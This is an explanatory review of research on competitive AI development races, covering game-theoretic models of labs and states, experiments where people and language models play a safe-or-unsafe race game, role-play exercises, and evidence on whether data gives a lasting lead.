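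More capable models are more dangerous, but safety knowledge builds up month by month and reduces the danger at every level of capability. A lab that slows down therefore has more safety knowledge when it reaches each level. A catastrophe at any one lab destroys what all three labs hope to earn.

If there is no catastrophe, each lab is worth something as a company, and one of them also wins a prize for commercial leadership. The prize makes up half of the industry's total value. A lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

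Gan then asks how much safer one more month would have to make the takeoff for labs to accept the delay. Let *V* be the amount by which the takeoff's total hazard, summed over all its months, would fall if every lab took a month longer. A common rule delays all the labs equally, so no lab's chance of the prize changes. They lose only the discount on later earnings, *r*, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent a month. They accept the delay if *V* is at least *r*.

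A lab that slows down alone, in a race among *N* labs, removes only one *N*th of that hazard. It also loses some of its chance of winning. If κ is the effect of a month's head start on a lab's odds and π is the prize's share of total value, the lab accepts the delay only if

*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, which is the same as *V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

With three labs, κ at 7.5 percent and π at one half, the right-hand side is about 8.3 percent, 33 times the figure for a common rule. Racing labs therefore reject many delays that they would all accept if they decided together.

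The formula contains two separate causes of haste. One is the contest for the prize, and the other is that each lab ignores the danger it creates for the others. Gan also calculated what would happen if only one of these causes were at work:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Racing, but each lab counts all the danger it creates** | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
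| **No prize for speed** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

Removing only the prize lowers the risk by 63 of the 69 percentage points that separate racing from a common rule, but if labs already count all the danger they create, removing it lowers the risk by only 27 points. The prize and labs' disregard for part of the danger reinforce each other, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the benefit of a delay needs three times the benefit before it will give up any of its chance to win. Averaged over these two cases, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the 69-point difference.

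The common rule in the table would nearly halt capability research for almost six years. Governments seem more likely to adopt a rule that could delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, and that would leave the risk at 47 percent. The results also depend heavily on decisiveness. If a head start helps half as much, racing labs take 29 months and the risk is 49 percent. If it helps twice as much, they take less than 15 months and the risk is 81 percent.

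### What Gan assumed and where the model fails

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which had chosen them by judgment. The speed at which safety research reduces danger also comes from that example. The group judged that a government cap on risk would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent, and Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause.

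Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the value of a head start so that they would choose to do so. Discounting and ignored danger explain only a small part of the assumed speed, so the prize has to explain the rest. The model therefore can't show that the prize is what makes real labs hurry. Gan acknowledges that setting the value this way largely determines the prize's share of the gap between the two thresholds for delay.

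Labs might also hurry because they think the danger is small, which Gan's results allow. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, discounting and ignored danger are enough to push labs past the assumed speed without any prize, and the model no longer fits. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so Gan argues the model's figure should be higher.

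Gan also ran the model with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Under a common rule, the risk falls to 3.8 percent and the takeoff lengthens to about 48 months, by the same formula for arrival dates. The difference in risk between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The prize accounts for 44 percent of this difference on average, so the danger that racers ignore becomes the larger cause.

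The model also fails if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, because no value of a head start then makes labs choose to spend half their computing power on research. The same total danger falls into fewer months, so a lab that slows down spends longer at very dangerous levels. This gap is serious because the AI Futures Project's published median forecasts for the takeoff run from 9 to 18 months. However, if Gan keeps the value of a head start at its original level, labs facing a nine-month takeoff race as fast as they can, with a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The failure therefore casts doubt on the assumed speed more than on the conclusion that competition makes labs hurry.

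### Restraint by one lab and publication by all

If one of Gan's three labs adopts the common rule's pace on its own, its rivals slow down only partly, from 50 percent of their computing power to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would bring. The careful lab's chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1 percent, by Gan's formulas.

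UChicago Harris gives a more hopeful account of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In that account, if a firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all the firms better off. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is large compared with the value of the companies, and by speeding up if it is small.

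A voluntary promise by all the labs to keep to the common pace wouldn't hold in Gan's model, because each could gain by speeding up again. (The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't limit speed.) But Gan's labs choose their pace only once, so unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models, they can't deter each other by threatening to race. Gan therefore probably underrates what voluntary agreements could achieve.

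Gan finds that if every lab immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without any agreement. They would all work from the same knowledge, so no lab could get ahead and research would no longer improve any lab's chance of winning the prize.

Publication would also remove the other cause of haste. When three labs work separately, a lab that does more research gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the danger. When they share everything, the same research brings their common arrival date forward by only a third as much, so the lab's benefit also shrinks to a third, in line with the share of the danger it counts.

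Real publication falls short of this. A lab that delays publication has a head start until it publishes. Labs may also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to hurry with that part. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, who can read whatever the labs publish, and includes nothing that makes labs publish in the first place.

The result still matters for the claim that know-how wins. In Gan's model, labs race because each can keep its discoveries to itself. If discoveries reached every competitor at once, no lab could win by making them first. Aschenbrenner wanted American labs to guard their secrets from China, but in Gan's model, secrecy among those labs also keeps them racing each other.

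### Whether fewer competitors would be safer

In Gan's model, as in that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, adding competitors makes the race more dangerous. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Polborn, who wrote the latter paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, had found the opposite a year earlier. In his *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), two competitors are the worst case.

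Each developer in that model decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but at some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The danger therefore depends only on the developer with the loosest restrictions.

A developer that is stricter than its loosest rival could relax its restrictions to the same level without adding any danger, and it would be more likely to win. So in any equilibrium where developers don't choose at random, all of them are equally loose. How loose they are depends only on the developer with the strongest desire to win relative to its fear of a catastrophe, however many cautious rivals it has. That developer would be the first to loosen its restrictions if the common level were stricter, and the others would then have no reason to remain stricter.

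Polborn gives each developer a chance of winning proportional to *x*^α, where *x* is how loose its restrictions are and α plays the part of decisiveness. Being 10 percent looser than a single rival wins 57 percent of the time when α is 3, and 95 percent of the time when α is 30. In his example, the danger rises in a straight line with *x*, and winning is worth only a tenth of what a catastrophe costs. His formula gives these chances of a catastrophe:

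| Number of developers | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| **3** | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| **5** | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| **10** | 2.6% | 21.1% |

These are the safest equilibria. There is always another equilibrium in which no developer has any restrictions, because a developer can't reduce the danger by being careful if the others aren't.

The risk falls as developers join because a developer that relaxes safety slightly is less likely to beat all its rivals, while a catastrophe would harm it just as much as before. In Gan's model, by contrast, each lab is a separate source of danger, so as labs are added, each can remove a smaller share of the total danger by slowing down.

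It isn't clear which model describes AI better. One uncontrolled system might be enough for a catastrophe, as in Polborn's model, but every lab that trains such systems adds another chance of one, as in Gan's. A single developer is better than several in both models, but a merger that turns five companies into two would help in Gan's model and do harm in Polborn's. If the competitors that matter are the United States and China, there are already two, which is the worst case in Polborn's model.

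### When a competitor that is behind cuts corners

In the models of Gan and Polborn, everyone ends up at the same pace or the same level of caution. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked preliminary, models a race between a leading state and a laggard. Both states gain technical knowledge over time, partly by chance, so the laggard may catch up. In each period, a state can wait or deploy the technology. If it deploys, it can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. Using the powerful version improves a state's odds of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the leader and the laggard alike.

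A laggard that is far behind has little to gain from a gamble, so it waits. It also waits if it doesn't much mind the leader winning. Stafford and colleagues write that Britain would be unlikely to take risks to beat the United States to a new weapon, while Russia might. When a laggard is waiting for either reason, the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up.

The opposite happens when enmity is high and the laggard is only slightly behind. The laggard can still win, but only by cutting corners on safety, so it cuts them. If it catches up, it no longer has to gamble and the danger falls. The leader may also deploy early to keep the laggard from acting recklessly.

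In this model, a lead is safe if it is large enough to make the other side give up, but a moderate lead over a determined enemy may be more dangerous than no lead. A policy meant to hold a rival back could therefore increase the danger if it only partly succeeds.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely, an effect called risk compensation. If a powerful version becomes somewhat safer, a state that would have used a weaker one may decide that the powerful version is now worth the risk. The effect matters less when enmity is high, because states are then more willing to use the powerful version anyway, and safety research makes it less dangerous.

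Gan's model has a milder form of the same effect. If every lab has to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, although the labs use the added protection to race faster. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1 percent.

### When states would rather stop

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that competitors won't stop however bad a disaster would be, because it would hit everyone. In the example with two firms, reaching AGI first was worth −2 and letting the rival get there was worth −8. If the loss from a disaster is 200 instead of 20, these values become −74 and −80, but the difference is still 6, so the firm still races. A worse disaster only widens the range of conditions in which competitors deploy AGI at an expected loss. The paper therefore looks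 instead to sharing the prize or making developers liable for the harm they cause.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which joining a moratorium on superintelligence is in each state's own interest if a disaster would do enough damage.

Two states each choose to race or to pause. There is a 15 percent chance of disaster if a racing state wins and none if a pausing state wins. A safe win is worth 1, a disaster costs *C*, and a rival's safe win is worth nothing in the harshest case. The chances of winning follow the same logistic formula as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, with decisiveness set to 10 in the main example. If two equal states make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but if only one races, it wins 82 percent of the time.

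If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), so racing pays only while *C* is below about 1.6. If the rival races, pausing is worth 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15*C* and racing is worth 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so racing pays until *C* reaches about 8.9. For two equal states, this gives:

| Cost of a disaster, compared with the value of a safe win | What can happen in equilibrium |
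|---|---|
| **Below 1.6** | Both race |
| **1.6 to 8.9** | Both race or both pause |
| **Above 8.9** | Both pause |

In the middle range, each state pauses only if it trusts the other to do so. A race model from RAND, an American research institute, similarly suggests that incentives will favour acceleration until states can coordinate on the basis of risks that each knows about and knows the other knows about.

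Inequality between the states can prevent a joint pause. If one state has a lead of 0.2 and *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the formulas give an equilibrium in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. Less decisive races make pausing easier. With equal states and a decisiveness of 5, the two dividing lines drop to about 0.8 and 2.2.

Roussel and colleagues get a different result because they assume that a state lowers the danger by holding back. In their model, a state that pauses while its rival races still wins 18 percent of the time, and then nothing goes wrong. A one-sided pause therefore reduces the chance of disaster from 15 to about 12 percent, which matters a great deal if the disaster is terrible enough. If a pausing state had no chance of winning, racing would be the better reply to a racing rival however large *C* was. Roussel and colleagues stress that they let a disaster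 be much worse than losing the race, but that alone doesn't explain their result, since Polborn and *Strategic Preemption* do the same and the competitors in their models still race.

Even then, two states that trusted each other could pause together. *Strategic Preemption* rules this out by assuming that a race is already under way and that each side takes for granted that the other will continue. Much therefore depends on whether a government thinks its rival will deploy no matter what the government itself does.

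Roussel and colleagues' "pause" also differs from an ordinary moratorium, because when both states pause, one of them still wins the whole prize, safely and without delay. Under a real moratorium neither would have superintelligence, so pausing would be less attractive unless both valued that outcome about as highly as an even chance of winning. The paper hasn't been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

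Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023 as evidence that governments are moving in this direction. These are signs that people take the danger more seriously, but they don't show that states now value avoiding it more than winning. The US Defense Department's statement that moving too slowly is the greater risk suggests that some officials don't.

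### The assumed trade-off between speed and safety

Critics can object that these models assume what people cite them to prove. In Polborn's model, developers become stronger by loosening their restrictions, and in Stafford and colleagues' model, states have to choose between a powerful version and a safe one. Any model that assumes such a trade-off will imply that competition reduces safety. The trade-off also often has little support outside the models. Rendall and colleagues, for example, state as a fact that developing AGI is faster and easier without regard for its safety, and cite an unpublished paper from 2022.

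These models assume that precautions slow developers down, so they are not evidence that precautions do. If customers prefer reliable products, a careful company might even be more likely to win. Still, some of what follows from the assumption is far from obvious, such as Polborn's finding that the most reckless competitor sets the level for all.

The best reply, made in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025), is that a race can reduce safety even if no one skips a test. Racing shortens the time between levels of AI capability, so researchers have less time to learn how to make each level safe before the next one arrives. Letting AI systems do the safety research doesn't remove the problem, because each generation of them also has less time to do it. Much safety research consists of measuring how dangerous a model is, and these measurements lose most of their value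 if competition keeps a developer from stopping when the results are bad.

In Gan's model, labs spend the same share of their computing power on safety whether they race or not, and racing is dangerous because it leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. The model assumes that safety research teaches labs something over time, which is a weaker assumption than that careful work slows a developer down. If safety research taught labs nothing, a delay in the model would only add months of exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down. The same could be true if researchers could learn little about making a more capable model safe until they had one to study. The case for slowing down therefore depends most on how much danger a month of delay removes. Nobody has measured this, so Gan had to derive it from a forecasting group's judgment.

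## Experiments with people and language models in simulated races

In the formal models, competitors work out what is best for them and act on it. Experimenters can test whether people do this by letting them race for real money, as Fernández Domingos and Han did in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026).

### An AI race between two people

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and paired them at random. Each participant played a company racing the other's to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, and each could see the other's last choice and progress. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe 1.5 steps.

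Choosing Unsafe also earned more points immediately. When both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and when both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. When their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. At the end, the player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

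At the end of the race, only a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Under the 60 percent cap, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

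This race is as decisive as the one in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because a lead of half a step wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race under the 90 percent cap, a player who chooses Unsafe just once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins outright, with only a 10 percent chance of a setback. But if both players choose Unsafe all the time, they can do very badly. The paper's formulas give these average earnings for each player:

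| Cap on the risk of a setback | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 61 |
| **60%** | 59 | 27 |
| **90%** | 59 | 7 |

At the two higher caps, the players therefore have much the same problem as the developers in the careful-or-fast game.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses, meaning they recorded them publicly before collecting the data. The data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent cap, but people chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time under both (from the second round on). They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe, but it did not.

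Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent cap after seeing the first results. People in that group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison of players' averages, but not in regressions that account for players' backgrounds and the influence paired players have on each other. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, about 69 percent of participants under the 10 percent cap were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent under the 60 percent cap. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that people become more careful when the danger to themselves grows.

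The data did not support their hypotheses, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. These exploratory analyses are less reliable than a preregistered test because a researcher who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had chosen it in the previous round. For a player who had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.607 in the fullest regression), which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later, although this effect fell just short of significance in the same regression.

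The evidence for following a rival is weaker in the type of model that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. That model has a separate baseline for each pair, so pairs that were risky throughout are less likely to look like pairs whose players copied each other. The coefficient falls to 0.282, which multiplies the odds by only 1.3, and is just short of statistical significance.

The paper's title comes from the finding that people took more risks when they fell behind, but this is its least secure result. Of the four main regressions that include a player's position in the race, being ahead significantly reduced Unsafe play in only one, and in two the estimate has the opposite sign. The significant effect applies when both players had just chosen Safe. When both had just chosen Unsafe, the same regression implies that the player in front was somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again.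 Falling behind could still increase risk-taking. Choosing Unsafe moves players forward, so the leaders include many people who were already inclined to choose it, which would make leaders look riskier and could hide the effect.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model of a population in which players imitate strategies that earn more. When imitation is strong, the model predicts that Unsafe play will almost disappear under the 90 percent cap, but the people in the experiment chose it more than half the time. The model fits their behaviour best when earnings have very little effect on which strategies spread and many choices are random. This mismatch is a reason to be cautious about all the formal models, because their competitors calculate much more carefully than these participants seem to have.

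### Why the experiment can't show that competition caused the unsafe choices

Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the cap on risk in their experiment. Every player had a rival, so there was no group without competition to compare with. The Unsafe option also paid more in every round, even without counting its effect on the race, so someone playing alone for the same payments might have chosen it just as often.

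The link between a player's choice and the rival's previous choice doesn't prove that one caused the other either, because each choice depends on everything both players have done before. Fernández Domingos and Han say their results shouldn't be read as the effect of one round on the next.

The danger in the game also fell only on the winner, who lost its earnings after a setback, whereas the AI disaster that people fear would harm the other developers and the public too. The experiment therefore leaves out one reason labs hurry in Gan's model, which is that each ignores the danger it creates for the others. It also gives players a way to be safe that real developers may not have. Under the 90 percent cap, a player can benefit from deliberately staying half a step behind, because the loser keeps its earnings whatever happens, but losing the race would not protect a developer from a shared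 disaster.

### Language models in the same race

A month later, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put language models into the same game. Fernández Domingos and Han were among the authors. Seven models each played two-player races against copies of themselves, under the same three caps on risk. In every round, a model received a written description of the race and answered Safe or Unsafe. The models and the people differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe during the first five rounds:

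| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 17% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 33% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54% |
| **People** | 56% |
| **Three Gemini Flash models** | 73% to 83% |

The models also responded differently to danger. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 12 to 15 percent of the time under every cap. Gemini 3 Flash always chose Unsafe under the 10 percent cap but 54 percent of the time under the 90 percent cap. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe under the lowest cap and almost never under the highest. People's choices changed much less than those of Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Opus 5.

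People varied more among themselves than the copies of most models did. Pham and colleagues used a computer to group races with similar sequences of moves, and found eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, but 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people but did not play as they did, since half of its races fitted none of the patterns.

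The rival's last choice was the best predictor of a person's next choice. This was also true for Claude Sonnet 5, but the rival's last choice was almost no help in predicting what GPT-5-nano would do next.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. We can't tell from these results whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, because the payments and the length of the instructions also changed with the size of the group.

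In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading, which seems to fit the title of the human study. But when the instructions described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50 percent) than when leading (63 percent). Pham and colleagues think this reversal probably arose because Unsafe choices had put the riskier players in front.

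In every model that Pham and colleagues tested with such descriptions, changing the executive from the most cautious type to the most risk-accepting raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points. Among people, a measured liking for risk made almost no difference. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the models had received something close to an instruction.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of questions about how a move would change the state of the race and 17 percent of questions about expected earnings. When they retold the same game as different stories, its share of Unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third. The newer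 models may have understood more, but we can't tell from their choices alone.

The study shows that language models differ in how they play a race, and that a sentence in the instructions can affect their play more than the payoffs do. This makes them poor stand-ins for the people who run AI companies. A researcher could get evidence that competition leads to recklessness by choosing a Gemini model, or evidence of the opposite by choosing GPT-5-nano. Neither result would show how a board that answers to investors, customers and regulators would act.

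### Experiments that changed the competition

Unlike these studies, *Gambling in risk-taking contests* (Embrey, Seel and Reiss, 2024) also tested people without a rival. Each participant watched the value of an imaginary project, which started at 15 and moved up or down by one every quarter of a second, more often down than up. Participants could stop the project at any time. In the contest, two people did this without seeing each other's project, and whoever stopped at the higher value won €1.50.

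Waiting loses value on average, but it can help a player win. If your rival stops at once with a value of 15, you can win by waiting until your project reaches 16. You will probably succeed, but if you don't, your project's value could fall a long way. This incentive should lead people in contests to hold on to bad projects. The same participants also made the decision without a rival, when the best choice was to stop immediately.

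People took risks in the contest, as the theory predicted, but they took similar risks when they had no rival. When the project was losing value fastest, they were more likely to stop at once in the contest than on their own. The contest seemed to give people an extra reason to continue only when the project was losing value at a moderate rate. Some people apparently enjoy gambling. Many of the Unsafe choices in the AI race game, which made up 56 percent of all choices, may therefore have had nothing to do with the rival.

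Other experiments give more support to the idea that competition increases risk-taking. Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) ran tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10 percent of participants followed that strategy in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. Participants took less risk when the tournament had fewer contestants, and also when they couldn't see what the winner of each round had done.

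Tournament participants who could see the winner's choice tended to follow it in the next round, much as players in the AI race tended to follow their rivals. This supports one side of the disagreement about openness, the worry that watching competitors makes people less careful. But these participants were probably copying someone who had gambled and been lucky. The tournaments didn't test openness as it works in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where firms watch each other to check that both are holding back.

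Spadoni and Potters (2018), in *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, compared contests with two players and contests with eight. They also varied how the winner was decided. The best performer always won in some contests, while in others a better performance only raised a player's chance of winning. Players were especially likely to take more risks when there were eight players and the best performer always won.

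The effect of decisiveness fits the formal models. The effect of the number of competitors seems to contradict Polborn's finding that more competitors make a race safer, but in his model taking a risk can end in catastrophe for everyone, while in this experiment a failed risk lowered only the risk-taker's own performance.

Spadoni and Potters didn't vary the winner's share of the reward, so their experiment tests decisiveness but not the winner-takes-most part of the claim. Embrey and colleagues describe a closer test by Kirchler and colleagues (2018), in which financial professionals and students chose investments, sometimes with pay that depended on doing better than others. Both groups took more risk under this tournament pay. The professionals also took more risk with incentives based on rank, which suggests that status can have some of the same effect as a large prize. But taking risks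 raised the average return in that experiment, so the participants may have been choosing sensibly.

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude from earlier tournament experiments that people often take greater risks when a contest is closer to winner-takes-all. In the contest run by Embrey and colleagues, however, a larger prize should make no difference to a rational player, because the only downside of taking a risk is a lower chance of winning. The size of the prize matters when a risk can lead to other losses, as in the careful-or-fast game.

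The AI race game would be a good way to test whether the winner-take-all prize leads people to choose Unsafe. The winner could receive 60 points and the loser 40, instead of 100 and nothing. Moving half a step ahead of a tied rival would then gain a player 10 points instead of 50. If people still chose Unsafe as often as they did with the original prize, the prize would be an unlikely explanation.

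### Whether leaders pull away

Kai-Fu Lee's argument about data depends on a small early lead growing larger. Economists have a similar theory of patent races, in which firms invest over several stages to reach an invention first. In a well-known version by Harris and Vickers, the leader invests more than the follower, and as the gap widens, the follower gives up, leaving the leader with a near-monopoly.

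*Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested this theory in an experiment and found little support for it. Leaders didn't invest more than followers unless the followers were a long way behind, and the race didn't approach a monopoly as the gap grew. Players who were level invested more near the end of the race, as the theory predicts. But players in general invested more as they made progress, which the theory doesn't explain, so the increase among level players may have had nothing to do with being level.

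A newer experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, gives leaders more of an advantage. Tied players made the most effort, then leaders, then followers. Starting behind also reduced a player's chance of winning. Together, the two experiments suggest that leads can last but that people don't reliably give up as soon as they fall behind.

The newer experiment also included spillovers, in which a player gains from the rival's knowledge. Players who had benefited from a spillover in one round invested more in the next. In Gan's model, by contrast, labs slow down when they share everything at once. The two results are compatible, because the players in the experiment could still get ahead of each other. A partial leak of know-how may help a follower stay in the race without giving the leader any reason to slow down.

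Both experiments measured how much players invested, not how much danger they accepted, and followers who invest less may still take more risks. Embrey and colleagues report that when Nieken and Sliwka (2010) gave one contestant a head start, the contestant who was behind tended to take higher risks. This is better evidence that falling behind leads to risk-taking than the AI race game provides, because the experimenters decided who started in front. It also fits Stafford and colleagues' model, in which a follower close to the leader cuts corners.

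### Role-play exercises

Experiments with two players and two choices leave out most of what happens in a real race, including spying, alliances and negotiations. Role-play exercises include these but give up experimental control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising that the researchers ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

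Players form four teams, which usually represent the governments of the United States and China and two large technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses its AI research and its political or military actions without knowing the other teams' choices. Teams can keep their actions secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI," which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

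Their findings are best read as the structured judgment of three experts. The three main facilitators each wrote down the patterns they remembered, and a colleague who hadn't run any of the games led them in combining their lists. The facilitators had also designed the game, and they had written records of only 17 of the 43 sessions. Many players already worked on AI or were training to do so, and five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. There was no comparison group, such as games in which the teams had no reason to race.

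With those limits, the facilitators' account matches several concerns about racing. Technology companies almost always raced each other. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority in their own plans. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that when all research was public, the companies nearly always ended up racing. Publication didn't have the calming effect it has in Gan's model, perhaps because companies could still compete for talented researchers and the next discovery.

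The games give mixed support to the claim that the best-informed party wins. Spying was very common, and teams often stole trained models or research secrets from each other. When research was secret, success often depended on hacking a rival or keeping the rival's hackers out. Yet several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn, a pattern that Gruetzemacher and colleagues call "winners take all rather than winner takes all". Know-how mattered, but few teams could keep it to themselves for long, partly because the facilitators sometimes introduced a breakthrough as an independent discovery that everyone could use.

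They also designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, so slow governments in the game are not independent evidence that real governments will be slow. How players responded to this situation is more informative. Many tried to negotiate near the end, when time was short, and usually failed to find terms both states could accept. Some signed agreements to slow down and secretly broke them. The losing side in a race sometimes used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

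Gruetzemacher and colleagues think teams had the best chance of a good outcome when they recognised the danger early, built trust over several years and agreed on strict verification. Even then, the facilitator usually had to roll dice to decide whether the AI was safe.

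## Evidence on whether more data secures a lasting lead

In the patent-race experiments, leaders kept some advantage but didn't reliably pull away from followers. Kai-Fu Lee's argument about data suggests why real companies might. A company with more users collects more data and uses it to improve its product, which attracts more users and brings in still more data.

Hagiu and Wright describe the same loop in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* but write that people usually "grossly overestimate the advantage that data confers." Even if extra data keeps improving the product and rivals can't find a substitute for that data, the loop locks in a leader only if users notice the improvement and choose the product because of it.

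### How the loop works in theory

*Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models competition between companies that can learn from data in two ways. They can pool data across users, as a search engine does when it uses one person's clicks to improve everybody's results, or learn about each user separately, as a music service does when it works out what a listener likes.

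Pooling data across customers helps a company win new ones, because a new customer benefits immediately from what the company learned from earlier users. Learning about each customer separately mainly helps a company keep its existing customers, because they would have to start again with a rival.

The value of a lead in data depends on the shape of the learning curve. If a product stops improving after its first million users, a company with ten million users has no better product than a company with two million. Customers' beliefs also matter, because people who expect a company to attract many users will expect its product to improve, and may choose it even if a rival's product is just as good today.

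Hagiu and Wright argue in *Data-enabled learning* that the advantage from having more data is usually weaker than ordinary network effects, such as those of a telephone system. A telephone becomes more useful as soon as more people own one, but a company with more data still has to use it to improve its product.

### Diminishing returns in language models

Researchers can measure how much data helps a language model by training many models on different amounts of text. The result is a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to its size and its training data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, after training more than 400 models:

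*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

Here *L* is the model's error in predicting the next piece of text, *N* is its number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training text. *E* is the error that would remain however large *N* and *D* became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

The estimated value of β is 0.28, so doubling the data multiplies the part of the error that depends on data by 2^(−0.28), or about 0.82, a cut of about 18 percent. Halving that part takes almost 12 times as much data.

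That estimate is now mainly of historical interest. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, refitted the formula to data they had reconstructed from the 2022 paper's charts. They got a β of about 0.366. At that value, doubling the data cuts the data-dependent error by about 22 percent, and halving the error takes between six and seven times as much data. This estimate is better, but it still describes the 2022 experiments, and developers have since changed both their models and their training text.

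More data therefore keeps helping, but each improvement takes more data than the last. A rival with less data can make up some of the difference by training a larger model, which shrinks the term containing *N*, or by training on the same text several times. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over a text improved models almost as much as the same quantity of new text, but further passes helped less and less.

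The formula doesn't measure how much customers value a lower error. In a highly decisive market, even a slightly better model might win most of them, so we also need evidence from companies that sell products.

### Forecasts at Amazon

Amazon predicts weekly demand for its products to decide how much stock to order. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2018) compared these forecasts with actual sales in 36 product lines over five years. It tested whether forecasts improved when Amazon had more products in a line, and when it had sold each product for longer.

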